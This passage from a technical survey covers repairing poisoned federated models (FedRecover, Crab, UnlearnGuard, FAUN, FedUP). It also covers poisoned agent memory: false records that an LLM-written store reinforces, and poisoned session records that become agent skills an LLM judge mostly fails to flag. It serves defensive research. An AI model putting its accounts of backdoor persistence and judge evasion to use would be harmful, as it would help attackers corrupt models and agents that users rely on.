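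In the one-number example, suppose the honest client's error is $w^2/2$, so its slope at $w$ is $w$ and the curvature is 1. At the poisoned value of 4, the client sent a slope of 4, and a learning rate of 0.5 lowered $w$ by 2. In the replay, $w$ is 0, so the server estimates the slope as $4 + 1 \times (0 - 4) = 0$, and $w$ stays at 0, as in clean retraining.

For a model with 10 million weights, the curvature matrix would have 100 trillion entries for each client in each round. The server therefore uses L-BFGS, a standard method that approximates the product of the matrix and a vector from a few earlier observations. With a single weight, for example, if the slope was 4 at one point and 1 at a point three units away, the curvature between them is about $(4-1)/3 = 1$. FedRecover similarly compares a client's old updates with the exact updates the client sends during the replay, and by default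 uses only the two most recent comparisons.

These observations go out of date as the model moves, and small errors build up over many rounds. FedRecover therefore involves the clients at certain points:

1. In the warm-up, the first 20 rounds by default, the remaining clients compute exact updates, which give the server its first curvature estimates.
2. The server then estimates the updates itself. In every tenth round, a periodic correction, all the remaining clients compute exact updates again and the server refreshes its estimates.
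3. If any value in an estimated update is unusually large, the server asks that client for the exact one. It sets the threshold so that at most one in a million values in the remaining clients' stored updates exceeds it in any round.
4. In the final tuning, the last five rounds, the clients again compute exact updates. On a dataset of shopping records, leaving this out raised the test error from 13% to 18%.

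If $T$ is the total number of rounds, $T_w$ the warm-up, $T_c$ the interval between corrections and $T_f$ the final tuning, each client works in about

$$T_w + T_f + \left\lfloor \frac{T - T_w - T_f}{T_c} \right\rfloor$$

rounds, not counting requests for unusually large estimates. For 2,000 rounds this gives 20 + 5 + 197 = 222, a saving of 88.9%. Cao and colleagues report an average saving of 88% on handwritten digits with 40 malicious clients out of 100. In that test the backdoor had worked on every triggered image, and both FedRecover and clean retraining reduced it to 1% with the same 7% test error. The server combined updates with a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values for each weight before averaging.

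An operator can also cut communication by retraining in fewer rounds with more local work in each. Cao and colleagues found that clean retraining with 50 batches of local training per round needed 35% less communication than FedRecover but more than 30 times as much client computation. FedRecover is therefore most useful when the clients are phones or other small devices.

The method also comes with a guarantee. If $w_t$ is the model that clean retraining would have reached in round $t$, then

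$$\lVert \hat w_t - w_t\rVert \le \left(\sqrt{1-\eta\mu}\right)^t \lVert \hat w_0 - w_0\rVert + \frac{1-\left(\sqrt{1-\eta\mu}\right)^t}{1-\sqrt{1-\eta\mu}}\;\eta M.$$

Here $M$ is the largest error in any estimated update, and $\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the clients' loss functions. The first term is zero if both runs start from the same model. When the learning rate is small, the second term approaches a limit of about $2M/\mu$ as training continues, so estimation errors do not grow indefinitely.

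The proof assumes that the server uses plain averaging, that it has detected every malicious client, and that each client's error is smooth and bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't have errors of that shape, so the evidence for neural networks comes from the experiments. The formula also doesn't guarantee that $M$ is small, and a large $M$ would make the ceiling useless.

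### The cost of keeping the history

Replay needs the stored updates of every client, because the server doesn't know in advance which clients will turn out to be malicious. For a model with 10 million 4-byte weights, one update takes 40 MB. If 100 clients take part in each of 500 rounds, their 50,000 updates take up 2 TB. Saving the global model from every round adds only 20 GB.

Two terabytes fit on one hard disk, so storage isn't much of an obstacle for a group of hospitals or banks, but it becomes one for training across large numbers of phones. Cao and colleagues used at most 200 GB in their experiments, but estimated that a million clients, each taking part in 100 rounds, would need 100 TB for an image model whose updates are only about 1 MB. With the 40 MB updates in the example, the same clients would need 4,000 TB.

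The server also has to start storing this history before it knows of any attack, and it can't store individual updates under secure aggregation. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the stored history may create a new risk to clients' privacy if someone breaks into the server after training. *PDLRecover* (2025) addresses this risk for decentralised training. Each client computes its own part of the recovery from private records, and the clients combine the parts without revealing them. This doesn't reduce the amount of history stored, and the paper leaves reducing the dependence on it to future work.

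*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents Crab, a method that stores only part of the training history. Crab keeps the 60% of rounds in which the global model changed most and, within those rounds, the 70% of clients whose updates were most similar in direction to the combined update. These settings store 42% of the full history, or 0.84 TB in the example, compared with 1 TB for FedEraser's default of saving every second round.

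Crab also avoids restarting from the beginning. After detection, the server adds up the malicious clients' influence over the stored rounds and restarts from the latest saved model at which that total is at most 30% of the honest clients' influence. It then adjusts the stored updates as FedEraser does. In tests with 20 clients and 40 training rounds, the replay usually started at rounds 5 to 7 when few clients were malicious and at rounds 2 to 3 when half were, so rollback skipped only a small part of the run. A recovery round on digits took 0.68 seconds, compared with 1.47 for clean retraining, but the saving was small on colour photographs, at 11.64 seconds compared with 12.14.

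Both of Crab's shortcuts could leave a backdoor in the model. The checkpoint it restarts from may already contain some of the attack, and a single malicious update can be enough to plant a backdoor. The server may also have no stored updates from an attacker whose updates pointed away from the average. Jiang and colleagues treat such a client's influence as negligible, but a backdoor can sit in weights that honest clients barely change, so the attacker's update need not resemble the combined one. The server might then choose a checkpoint that already contains the backdoor. Jiang and colleagues prove a limit on the distance between Crab's model and the retrained one, but the limit generally grows when the server restarts from a later checkpoint.

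### Accuracy and speed in later tests

Later comparisons by other teams have been less favourable than the original papers. Zhao and colleagues ran the three replay methods on the digit model described earlier, whose backdoor worked on almost every triggered image. In a separate run, an attack on overall performance cut accuracy to 70.4%.

| Method | Accuracy after the attack on overall performance | Accuracy after the backdoor attack | Backdoor success after repair | Time to repair the backdoor (seconds) |
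|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean retraining | 97.8% | 97.8% | 0.3% | 406 |
| FedEraser | 95.3% | 91.8% | 1.1% | 490 |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 90.4% | 0.5% | 744 |
| Crab | 93.6% | 93.7% | 0.8% | 338 |

All three methods removed the backdoor almost completely, but they lost between 4.1 and 7.4 percentage points of ordinary accuracy, and FedEraser and FedRecover took longer than clean retraining. FedRecover's longer running time is consistent with its 88% saving, because the saving counts the rounds in which clients have to work, while the running time also includes the server's estimation. Simulated clients in a laboratory are fast and always available, but with real phones, the waiting and communication that FedRecover avoids would probably matter far more than the server's computing time.

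The comparison also somewhat disadvantaged FedEraser. Zhao and colleagues ran it for the same 200 rounds as the original training, although half of its expected speed-up comes from replaying fewer rounds. They were also testing their own method, which keeps only a short window of the malicious clients' updates and edits the finished model.

The gap in accuracy is harder to dismiss because Wang and colleagues also found one. After an attack on overall performance, with no attackers left in the recovery, FedRecover's test error on digits was 15% when the server used a trimmed mean and 11% when it used the median value for each weight, compared with 6% and 7% for clean retraining. With plain averaging, both methods had an error of 5%. FedRecover may therefore match clean retraining only when its settings suit the task, so an operator should compare the recovered model's accuracy with its accuracy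 before the attack.

### Attackers who wait for the recovery

FedRecover collects exact updates from clients in roughly a tenth of the rounds, and an attacker the detector missed can use those rounds to interfere with the repair. Cao and colleagues tested this with ordinary attacks. FedRecover's error stayed close to that of clean retraining, except under plain averaging when the detector missed 40% or more of the attackers.

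Wang and colleagues designed BadUnlearn to attack the recovery itself. Some malicious clients behave honestly throughout the original training, so there is nothing for the detector to find. During the recovery, they send updates meant to pull the rebuilt model back towards the poisoned one. In the main experiment, the server removed 20 detected attackers from 100 clients, and 20% of the remaining 80 were hidden attackers. The table gives error rates on digits when the original training faced an attack on overall performance and the recovery faced BadUnlearn. The clean retraining column comes from a run without hidden attackers.

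| Rule for combining updates | Poisoned model | FedRecover | UnlearnGuard-Dist | UnlearnGuard-Dir | Clean retraining, no hidden attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 23% | 24% | 7% | 6% | 5% |
| Median | 41% | 39% | 14% | 9% | 7% |
| Trimmed mean | 20% | 23% | 14% | 6% | 6% |

Under the BadUnlearn attack, FedRecover left the model about as compromised as it was before recovery. In the backdoor test with plain averaging, the recovered model misclassified 4% of ordinary digits but gave the attacker's label to 98% of triggered ones. The median and the trimmed mean had already blocked that backdoor in the original training, and BadUnlearn barely revived it. The attack was almost as damaging when the attacker didn't know which aggregation rule the server used. As the share of undetected attackers rose from 5% to 50%, FedRecover's error rose from 12% to 89%.

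Wang and colleagues did not run clean retraining against the hidden attackers, but clean retraining would probably not avoid the problem, since those attackers would take part in every round.

The two UnlearnGuard columns are versions of the team's defence. The server estimates updates as FedRecover does, but checks each estimate against the same client's stored updates $\tilde g_i$ from the last few rounds of the original run, by default five. UnlearnGuard-Dist accepts the estimate $\bar g_i^t$ if

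$$\max_{t_1}\,\lVert \bar g_i^t - \tilde g_i^{t_1}\rVert \;\le\; \max_{t_2,\,t_3}\,\lVert \tilde g_i^{t_2} - \tilde g_i^{t_3}\rVert,$$

where $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$ range over those recent rounds. The estimate must be no further from any of the client's recent stored updates than the two most different of those are from each other. If it fails, the server asks the client for an exact update.

The second version, UnlearnGuard-Dir, is supposed to check that the estimate points in a plausible direction before scaling it to the median length of the recent stored updates, but the check as printed doesn't do this. It accepts an estimate if its highest cosine similarity to the stored updates is no greater than the highest similarity among the stored updates themselves. Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. Any update has a similarity of 1 with itself, so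 every estimate passes unless the check excludes these self-comparisons. Even then, an estimate pointing the opposite way passes.

If the code follows the printed formula, the server stops requesting exact updates from clients after the first five rounds. That alone could explain much of the protection, because hidden attackers can only interfere when the server requests something from them. Wang and colleagues don't report how many rounds of client work UnlearnGuard needs, so the effect of the filter is hard to separate from the effect of requesting updates less often.

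Neither check examines the exact updates that clients send. The defence relies mainly on stored updates from when the hidden attackers were still behaving honestly. If an undetected attacker had also poisoned the original training, that attacker's stored updates would be poisoned too, and an estimate resembling them would pass.

UnlearnGuard has the same proven bound as FedRecover, under the same assumptions about the shape of the clients' errors and the size of the estimation errors. The proof also assumes that the server detected all the malicious clients in the original training, so it doesn't cover the situation the defence is for. The support for UnlearnGuard in that situation is therefore experimental. It withstood an attacker who knew the filtering rule, with errors of 6% to 16% for the distance version and 5% to 8% for the direction version. But all the reported results are for handwritten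 digits, and the method used as much as 200 GB of stored history.

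## Removing the influence from the finished model

Replay needs a long history of updates, and many operators won't have kept one. Another group of methods edits the poisoned global model's weights directly and needs at most the last few rounds of updates. Honest clients then train briefly to repair the damage caused by the editing.

Earlier work relied mainly on two techniques. Gradient ascent, or reversed training, raises the model's error on the data to be forgotten, but in federated learning only the attacker holds those data. Distillation is used after the server subtracts the attacker's updates, which damages the model. It restores accuracy by training the damaged model to copy the old model's answers on clean data.

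### FAUN: subtracting a strengthened estimate of the attack

Zhao and colleagues call their method FAUN, short for Federated Adversarial Unlearning. The server needs the poisoned global model, the last ten updates from each malicious client, and a small clean dataset of its own, called the proxy dataset. In practice, the server has to keep the last ten rounds of updates from every client, which takes 40 GB instead of 2 TB in the earlier storage example.

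Repair starts from the poisoned model, $\hat w_0$, and goes as follows.

1. For each malicious client $i$, the server averages the last $R_m = 10$ updates before training stopped at round $R$. The average smooths out variation between rounds and keeps the direction in which the attacker consistently pushed:

$$\bar g^i = \frac{1}{R_m}\sum_{r=0}^{R_m-1} g^i_{R-r}$$

2. The server strengthens this estimate. It searches for an extra change $\delta$, no longer than $\epsilon = 1$, that most increases the error $L$ on the proxy data:

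$$\delta_t^i = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L(\hat w_t - \bar g^i - \delta;\, D_{\text{proxy}})$$

3. The server adds $\delta_t^i$ to $\bar g^i$ and averages the results over all the malicious clients, which gives $\bar g_t^*$.
4. The honest clients train on the current model as usual. The server applies their combined update, $\mathcal{A}_t$, at the learning rate $\eta$ and also subtracts the estimate:

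$$\hat w_{t+1} = \hat w_t - \eta\,\mathcal{A}_t - \lambda_t\,\bar g_t^*$$

5. The factor $\lambda_t$ is 1 for the first ten rounds and 0 afterwards, so the remaining 40 rounds are ordinary honest training.

The printed formulas do not make it entirely clear why this works. Zhao and colleagues define an update as a gradient, and the server subtracts gradients during ordinary training. Subtracting the attacker's gradient again would repeat the attack, so the method makes sense only if the stored updates are changes to the weights. The formula for $\delta$ is also odd, because it selects the extra change that leaves the model worst at its ordinary task after the subtraction, and the server then applies that change. The proxy data are clean, so they provide no information about the trigger for this search.

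Each elimination round therefore seems to damage the model's ordinary performance, which honest training then rebuilds. Part of FAUN's success may come from that damage rather than from an accurate estimate of the attack. Subtracting a random change of the same size would help test this, but Zhao and colleagues don't report such a run.

The size of the subtraction also matters. If updates are changes to the weights, six attackers among 20 equally weighted clients supply 30% of each round's change. Subtracting the attackers' full average update ten times therefore cancels roughly what they contributed in 33 of the original 200 training rounds. This avoids some of the over-correction that made plain subtraction of the whole history fail, but leaves much of the repair to honest clients.

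On the digit model described earlier, FAUN cut the backdoor's success rate from 99.8% to 0.5%. It took 124 seconds, compared with 406 for clean retraining, mostly because it ran for 50 rounds instead of 200. Two elimination rounds brought backdoor success below 10%, and eight or more brought it below 1%. After the attack on overall performance, FAUN restored accuracy to 96.3%, compared with 97.8% for retraining. It also cut backdoor success to below 3% at every other share of malicious clients tested.

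### FedUP: zeroing the weights the attackers fought over

*FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025) sets a small share of the weights to zero instead of subtracting updates. The server needs only the previous global model and the models that clients sent in the last round before the repair (about 4 GB in the same example), and no data of its own.

1. The server averages the malicious clients' models and, separately, the honest clients' models.
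2. It gives each weight $j$ a score, which is high if the two groups disagree about the weight and the weight is large in the global model:

$$s_j = \left(w_j^{\text{mal}} - w_j^{\text{hon}}\right)^2 \lvert w_j^{\text{global}}\rvert$$

3. In each layer, it marks the highest-scoring weights. The list of marked weights is the mask.
4. It takes the average of the honest models and sets the marked weights to zero, but only in the convolutional and fully connected layers, since cutting weights everywhere could wreck the network.
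5. The honest clients train this model for a few recovery rounds. They can change the zeroed weights again.

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the global model, the honest average is 0.52 and the malicious average is 0.80. Its score is 0.28² × 0.50, or about 0.039. A second weight is 0.05 in both the global model and the honest average, and 0.40 in the malicious average. The attackers moved it further, but it scores only 0.35² × 0.05, or about 0.006, so the server would zero the first weight before the second. A backdoor that depends on small weights might therefore survive. The printed algorithm also multiplies by the signed weight, not its magnitude, which would put every negative weight at the bottom of the ranking. The accompanying text describes magnitudes, so this may be a notation error.

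The share of weights to zero, $P$, depends on how similar the honest clients' models are. Romandini and colleagues convert the similarity into a number $z$ between 0 and 1 and use

$$P = (0.15 - 0.01)\,z^5 + 0.01.$$

The server can zero more weights when clients have similar data, because malicious updates stand out more clearly and honest training restores lost knowledge faster. The paper gives $z$ as about 0.98 for similar clients and 0.78 for dissimilar ones and recommends zeroing about 10% and 5% of the weights, respectively, though its formula gives about 14% for similar clients. The best values in the experiments were 10–12% and 3–6%, so an operator would still need to tune the setting.

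Romandini and colleagues tested federations of 5, 10 and 20 clients, of which between 30% and just under 50% were malicious. In the backdoor tests, adding a white square to pictures made an image classifier give 73–93% of them the attackers' label. FedUP reduced this to 2–5%, always within one percentage point of clean retraining, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most two points. FedUP also came within two points of retraining in tests with deliberately swapped labels, on the same colour photographs and on pictures of clothing.

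Across all these tests, FedUP needed one to four recovery rounds, compared with 19 to 75 for retraining. The paper doesn't report times in seconds, so FedUP's speed isn't directly comparable with FAUN's.

The table shows backdoor results for both methods. The FedUP rows are for nine malicious clients out of 20.

| Method and task | Attack success before | After repair | After clean retraining | Ordinary accuracy before | After repair |
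|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN, handwritten digits | 99.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 97.8% | 97.3% |
| FAUN, colour photographs | 88.2% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 83.9% | 84.4% |
| FAUN, news articles | 44.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 88.6% | 90.2% |
| FedUP, colour photographs, similar clients | 93% | 3% | 2% | 75% | 74% |
| FedUP, colour photographs, dissimilar clients | 90% | 3% | 2% | 73% | 71% |

Romandini and colleagues also tested whether it mattered which weights they chose. Expelling the attackers and simply continuing to train reduced the backdoor over ten rounds but didn't eliminate it, and zeroing random weights helped only a little. Choosing weights by the size of the malicious clients' weights alone removed the backdoor, but recovery then took eight to ten rounds and sometimes fell short of the original accuracy.

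### An attacker who stopped earlier

FAUN uses the attackers' last ten updates and FedUP uses their last one, so both assume that the attackers were still attacking shortly before the repair. Romandini and colleagues make this assumption explicit, stating that removal in their tests takes place in a round when malicious behaviour is present.

FAUN and FedUP may fail to remove a backdoor that the operator discovers late. An attacker might plant one in round 300 and behave honestly until someone discovers it in round 2,000. The attacker's recent updates would look like anyone else's, so FAUN would subtract a harmless estimate and FedUP would zero weights that had little to do with the backdoor. Where clients participate only occasionally, as phones do, the attacker may not have taken part in the last round. Both methods also need individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

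Romandini and colleagues present as a theorem that FedUP removes the attackers' influence as long as the attackers are a minority. The proof assumes that the weights on which the attackers and the other participants disagree most carry the attack. That is plausible during an attack, but it would need to be proved for an old one.

### Evidence that unlearning leaves poison behind

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under favourable conditions. One operator held all the training data, knew every poisoned example and could use up to 10% of the original training computation for the repair. The methods included gradient ascent, continued training on clean data, and SCRUB, a distillation method. They poisoned an image classifier and GPT-2 with attacks that lowered overall accuracy, attacks on particular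 inputs, and a harmless poison designed for measurement.

No method matched clean retraining across all the attacks. In one test, 750 poisoned images out of 50,000 had cut the classifier's accuracy to 81.7%. Retraining raised it to 89.2%, continued training on clean data to 87.7% and SCRUB to 85.5%. Gradient ascent lowered it to 10%, which is no better than random guessing. Continued training did well in this test but typically failed against attacks aimed at particular inputs. Gradient ascent reduced the effect of those attacks on the image classifier but did not help similarly on GPT-2.

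The harmless poison is the most informative part of the study, because it can reveal leftover influence that has no visible effect on behaviour. The team added random noise $\xi_z$ of strength $\epsilon_p$ to some training images $z$, left their labels unchanged and kept a copy of the noise. After unlearning, they measured how far the model's sensitivity to each clean image still lined up with the noise once added to it:

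$$I_z = \frac{\langle g_z, \xi_z\rangle}{\epsilon_p \lVert g_z\rVert}$$

Here $g_z$ is the slope of the model's error as the pixels change. These scores average zero if the model has never trained on the noise, and above zero if it has. An auditor can set a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of cases with fresh noise. If unlearning worked perfectly, the same threshold would flag 1% of the supposedly forgotten images, but it flagged more than that.

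Most of the methods did well on the standard test, which checks whether the model's error on an example is low enough to suggest that the model trained on that example. An auditor using only that test would have wrongly concluded that the influence was gone.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for why repairs can fail, which they checked on simple models built on a classifier's features. First, poisoned examples moved the model much further than the same number of ordinary ones, so a repair with a small computing budget may not fully reverse the change. Second, in a separate regression test, the poison moved the model in directions almost at right angles to those in which clean data push it. This second result resembles the backdoors that outlast honest training because they sit in weights that honest clients rarely change. If it holds for larger models, more clean training won't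 be enough, and a repair has to use the poisoned data itself.

FAUN and FedUP use the poison, through the malicious clients' updates. The study didn't include either of them among its eight methods and didn't involve federated training, so it doesn't show that they fail. But gradient ascent also uses the poison, and that didn't make it reliable.

Later work mostly points the same way. *MUBox*, a 2025 comparison of unlearning methods, also assumes that the operator knows all the poisoned data, and its results varied widely with the type and setting of the attack. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) finds that slightly altered inputs can still distinguish an unlearned model from a retrained one, even when no data was poisoned. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers use the word "unlearning" too loosely, and recommends poisoning as a test because it checks whether the influence on behaviour is gone,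 not just whether the model has stopped repeating particular text.

### When the operator has found only part of the poison

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor by putting a small white patch on 500 of 50,000 training images and relabelling them. Retraining without the identified images brought no improvement until the operator had found at least 80% of them, because roughly 100 leftover images, about 0.2% of the data, were enough to rebuild the backdoor. A retrained model is therefore a poor standard for judging removal when some poisoned data may remain unidentified, as *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also notes.

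One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did work when the operator had found only 10% of the poison. It shrinks weights that matter far more to the identified poison than to the rest of the data. The patch depended on a few such weights, some hundreds of times more important to the poison. The method failed completely when the attacker had swapped labels between cats and dogs, because that confusion was spread over many weights. It also lowered ordinary accuracy by about nine points. Schoepf and Foster (2024) refined the method in *Potion* and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

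Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain these mixed results by how regular the corruption is. A trigger pattern is highly regular, so a few missed examples teach the model the whole rule. Random wrong labels have nothing in common, so each missed one does damage only to itself. Their method, REM, tries to handle both:

1. It adds spare, untrained neurons to the model.
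2. It trains the original part to stop giving the wrong answers on the identified poison, without using the other data, which may contain more poison.
3. It repairs ordinary accuracy with the whole training set and sends the identified poison through one fixed path in the spare neurons, so that corruption collects there.
4. It deletes the spare neurons.

The team tested REM on an image classifier with 1,000 corrupted images and averaged the results over three kinds of corruption and ten identification rates, from 10% to 100%. The repaired model correctly labeled 81.2% of the corrupted images, compared with 53.6% after retraining without the identified images and 35.3% with no repair. Ordinary accuracy was about 90% in all three cases.

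This addresses partial identification, but so far only for image classifiers that one operator trains. REM assumes access to the full training set, which a federated server never has. Goel and colleagues also assume that the identified poison is a random sample of all the poison. In a federation, the attackers who escape detection may have behaved differently from those who were caught, perhaps by using another trigger.

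FAUN and FedUP have no special protection against undetected attackers, who would take part in the training after the edit. FedUP would also include those attackers' models in the honest average.

### Checking a repair against clean retraining

A low success rate on a known trigger shows only that this trigger no longer changes the answer. The attacker may have planted another one, and the known trigger may still have some influence that is too weak to change the answer. In the earlier case of a trigger whose push is four times as strong as it needs to be, a repair that removes 80% of the push leaves it at 0.8 of the required strength. The success rate drops to nearly zero, but a more prominent version of the trigger or some later training might bring the backdoor back.

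The score can also be low because the repair ruined the model, as happened with the digit models that the server rebuilt from unadjusted updates. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) therefore counts a backdoor as removed only if the model also labels triggered pictures correctly again.

Each measurement of a repaired model should come close to the result for a model retrained without the poisoned contributions, which is often not zero. In one FedUP test on pictures of clothing, the repaired model still matched the attackers' data 20% of the time. This doesn't indicate a failed repair, because the retrained model matched it 21% of the time.

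*Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same with ordinary clients. A model retrained without a client still handled most of that client's pictures correctly, because other clients had similar ones. The paper concludes that unlearning should remove only what the model learned from that client alone. Many evaluations still give higher scores to methods that remove more than this. For example, *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (2026) counts lower accuracy on the removed client's data as stronger removal.

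The comparison can also expose influence that a trigger test misses. Romandini and colleagues ran FedUP on an honest client that the detector had wrongly flagged as malicious, in a federation where clients had similar data. Accuracy on that client's data fell from 99% to 86%, while accuracy on new pictures was 76%. A model that had never trained on the client's pictures should do about as well on them as on new ones, so the extra ten points are probably influence that FedUP left behind. Romandini and colleagues see the gap as desirable because the client's data were good, but FedUP might leave similar traces of a malicious client.

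Formal verification schemes offer limited help against attackers. In *PrivEraserVerify* (2026), the departing client fingerprints its own updates during training and later queries the model to check that the fingerprint's influence has dropped below a threshold. A malicious client could lie about the result. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* describes certificates that the model is close to a clean retrain, which a third party could check. Such a certificate rules out a backdoor only if the difference it allows from the clean retrain is smaller than the change needed to plant one.

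An operator who can't retrain the real model can still test the repair on a small one. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe a procedure of planting a known poison, training, running the removal method and measuring what remains. For a federation, the operator could simulate a few dozen clients, make some malicious and retrain without them for comparison. The test should include an attacker who stops attacking long before the repair and one whom the detector misses, since the published tests of FAUN and FedUP cover neither.

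## How a poisoned text entry persists and gives rise to new lessons

Deleting a poisoned entry from a lesson store is easy, but agents may have been reading it for months before an operator discovers it. Each time an agent acts on the entry and records what happened, the store gains a new entry that remains after the original is deleted.

### Expiry, overwriting and retrieval

Using a poisoned text entry doesn't change its words, even after a thousand sessions, whereas honest training can wear down a backdoor in a model's weights. The entry can still lose its influence even if nobody ever identifies it as poisoned, though Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* that earlier work on agent memory described contamination as a one-way process.

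A store may drop entries after a fixed period or when it reaches a size limit. Dropping entries by age would eventually remove a poisoned entry that nobody had noticed, but keeping the entries that agents retrieve most often would protect a poisoned entry for as long as it was doing harm.

Another entry can also overwrite the poisoned one, as when Anthropic's "dreaming" job finds a contradiction. This helps if the job keeps the correct entry, but it could keep the poisoned one instead.

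An entry can also go unused because searches return other entries instead. Suppose a search returns eight random entries on a topic. An agent has an 80% chance of seeing the poisoned one if the store has ten such entries, but a 5% chance if it has 160. A search that ranks entries by relevance might never return it. But if an operator later deletes the entries ranked above it, or a user asks a question that matches it more closely, agents will start reading it again.

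These changes affect only the original entry. They do nothing about what agents wrote while they were still reading it.

### A store that a model writes to itself

Chen, Chen and colleagues measured this reinforcement in a deliberately simple store. Each run was about one invented fact, such as a company figure of 68.91 million, and the false version differed from the true one by a single digit. The store began with ten records, nine of them false in the main tests. The system then repeated these steps 150 times:

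1. It picked eight of the store's records at random.
2. A language model read them and answered an ordinary question about the figure.
3. The system added the answer to the store as a new record.

Nobody deleted anything, and no attacker intervened after the start, so every later error came from the model's own answers.

Most runs ended near one of two extremes. Of 220 runs across five models, 173 ended with false records in the majority, which the researchers call capture. Another 39 largely recovered, with false records below a third of the store, and only eight ended in between. In one run, the false share fell from 90% to 6.9% without outside help.

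Two runs with the same model had opposite outcomes, even though seven of the first eight records the model read in each were false. In one run the model answered correctly anyway, gave 148 correct answers out of 150, and left the store mostly correct. In the other it repeated the false figure and never gave a correct answer, so the store ended up 99.4% false. Deleting the nine original false records from that store would leave 150 wrong records and one correct one.

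Let $f$ be the share of false records, $n$ the number of records, and $p(f)$ the probability that the model's next answer is false. The expected change after one more answer is

$$\mathbb{E}[f_{\text{next}}] - f = \frac{p(f)-f}{n+1}.$$

With one false record in ten, $f$ is 10%. If the model gives a false answer 30% of the time, the expected share rises to 11.8% after the next record is added. If it always answers correctly, the share falls to 9.1%. The extremes arise because $p(f)$, the chance that the model adds a false record, increases with the share of false records it reads. When the researchers replaced the model with a weighted coin whose odds did not depend on the records, many runs ended in the middle.

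The formula describes only the average. For four of the five models, the average change from the 90% starting point was downward, yet most of their runs still ended in capture. The researchers could predict how often each model's runs would end in capture if they measured its copying habits on enough topics. They could not explain why the first few answers determined the outcome of so many runs.

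A store that starts with one false record and nine true ones is closer to the case of a single poisoned entry. A separate test on fewer models varied the search method and added 90 unrelated records to the store.

| How the system chose the eight records | Captured runs, starting with 1 false record in 10 | Captured runs, starting with 9 false records in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the records on the topic | 53% | 93% |
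| Ranked by similarity to the question | 3% | 100% |
| Ranked, with only one copy of each answer | 90% | 83% |

With random retrieval, one false record in ten was enough to take over about half of the stores. Ranking nearly eliminated these takeovers. In a preliminary check, the ranked search returned the same eight records at every step, so the model never read its own newer answers. The store then moved towards whichever answer dominated at the start, so ranking wouldn't help if that answer was false. None of the three ranking methods examined could favour the true figure, because the question doesn't contain the answer.

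The third row may matter for stores that merge duplicates. Showing one copy of each answer made the single false record look as well supported as the nine true ones. The researchers caution that the search filled the remaining places with unrelated records, which could also have affected the result. Still, a background job that condenses nine correct entries into one might similarly remove the evidence that most sessions agreed.

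Adding correct records helped mainly when it happened early. In stores that started 90% false and received 150 new records, 20% of runs ended in capture when the first 15 were guaranteed to be true, compared with 40% when the last 15 were and 47% when none were. With 45 guaranteed true records, the figures were 7% when they came first and 47% when they came last. Adding 15 true records cuts a 90% false share to 36% in a store of ten, but only to about 82% in a store of 145. An operator who discovers the poisoning late is therefore unlikely to fix the store just by adding correct entries.

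A filter that accepted new records only when they agreed with the majority made the problem worse. Once most records in the store were false, the filter rejected corrections, and the share of false records reached 99.3% for every model.

The models had no prior knowledge of the invented facts to check the records against. When the researchers used the capitals of 36 real places and all eight retrieved records were false, the models repeated the error 71% of the time for the capitals they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best, compared with 100% for invented facts. A company's internal procedures are probably closer to invented facts, since a general-purpose model has no independent knowledge of them. Larger models did no better, with 85% of their runs ending in capture, including all 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

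The experiment concerns one fact in a store that never deletes or overwrites anything. Chen, Chen and colleagues say their upper limit on the false share no longer holds once entries can be overwritten. They cite separate work on stores that allow overwriting, which finds that the share of errors settles at a steady level. The experiment is good evidence that an honest agent can multiply an error, but its percentages are not estimates for deployed systems.

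### From a session record to a skill

In the experiment, each new record repeated a fact in the same form, but a working lesson store also rewrites its contents. The support agent from the earlier example has learned from poisoned material to merge similar-looking tickets without checking whose they are. That bad advice could develop as follows.

1. **Session record.** The log shows that the agent saw two similar tickets, merged them and received no complaint. It includes the ticket numbers and every action the agent took.
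2. **Lesson.** A language model reads the log and writes, "Merge tickets that describe the same problem." The ticket numbers are gone, and so is any sign that the agent never compared the accounts.
3. **Summary.** A background job groups this lesson with honest ones about duplicate tickets and writes a single entry from all of them. The sentence about merging now seems to reflect several sessions.
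4. **General rule.** The system turns the summary of past cases into an instruction for future ones: "Merge duplicate tickets before replying."
5. **Skill.** The system packages the rule as a named procedure with a description, steps and perhaps some code, and saves it in a separate library. An agent that handles a ticket chooses the skill by its description and follows it.

At each step the text becomes shorter and more general, and loses details that would help a reader recognise the mistake. It also changes from evidence about what happened once, in a session record, to an instruction that the agent expects to follow, in a skill.

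Not every system goes through all five steps. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that build skills from session records. Trace2Skill uses separate language models to analyse successful and failed sessions, then merges their findings in stages. SkillClaw groups sessions from many users by the skill they involve, and a language model decides whether to refine an existing skill, create a new one or do nothing. SkillClaw sends any accepted change to all users, so one user's sessions can change how every other user's agent behaves.

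### Skills that outlast their sources

In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed poisoned session records through two other skill-building systems, SkillX and Anything2Skill. They used 150 session records, 20 of them clean, and the main results come from one set of 65 poisoned records. A language model used as a judge labeled the records, and then the skills the systems made from them, as malicious or benign.

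With SkillX, the judge flagged 98.5% of the records but only 11.4% of the skills. A simpler detector that looked for risky patterns flagged 44.6% of the records and 11.0% of the skills. When Anything2Skill read the records as documents, it produced skills from only 27 of the 65. The judge flagged all of the records but only 44.4% of the resulting skills.

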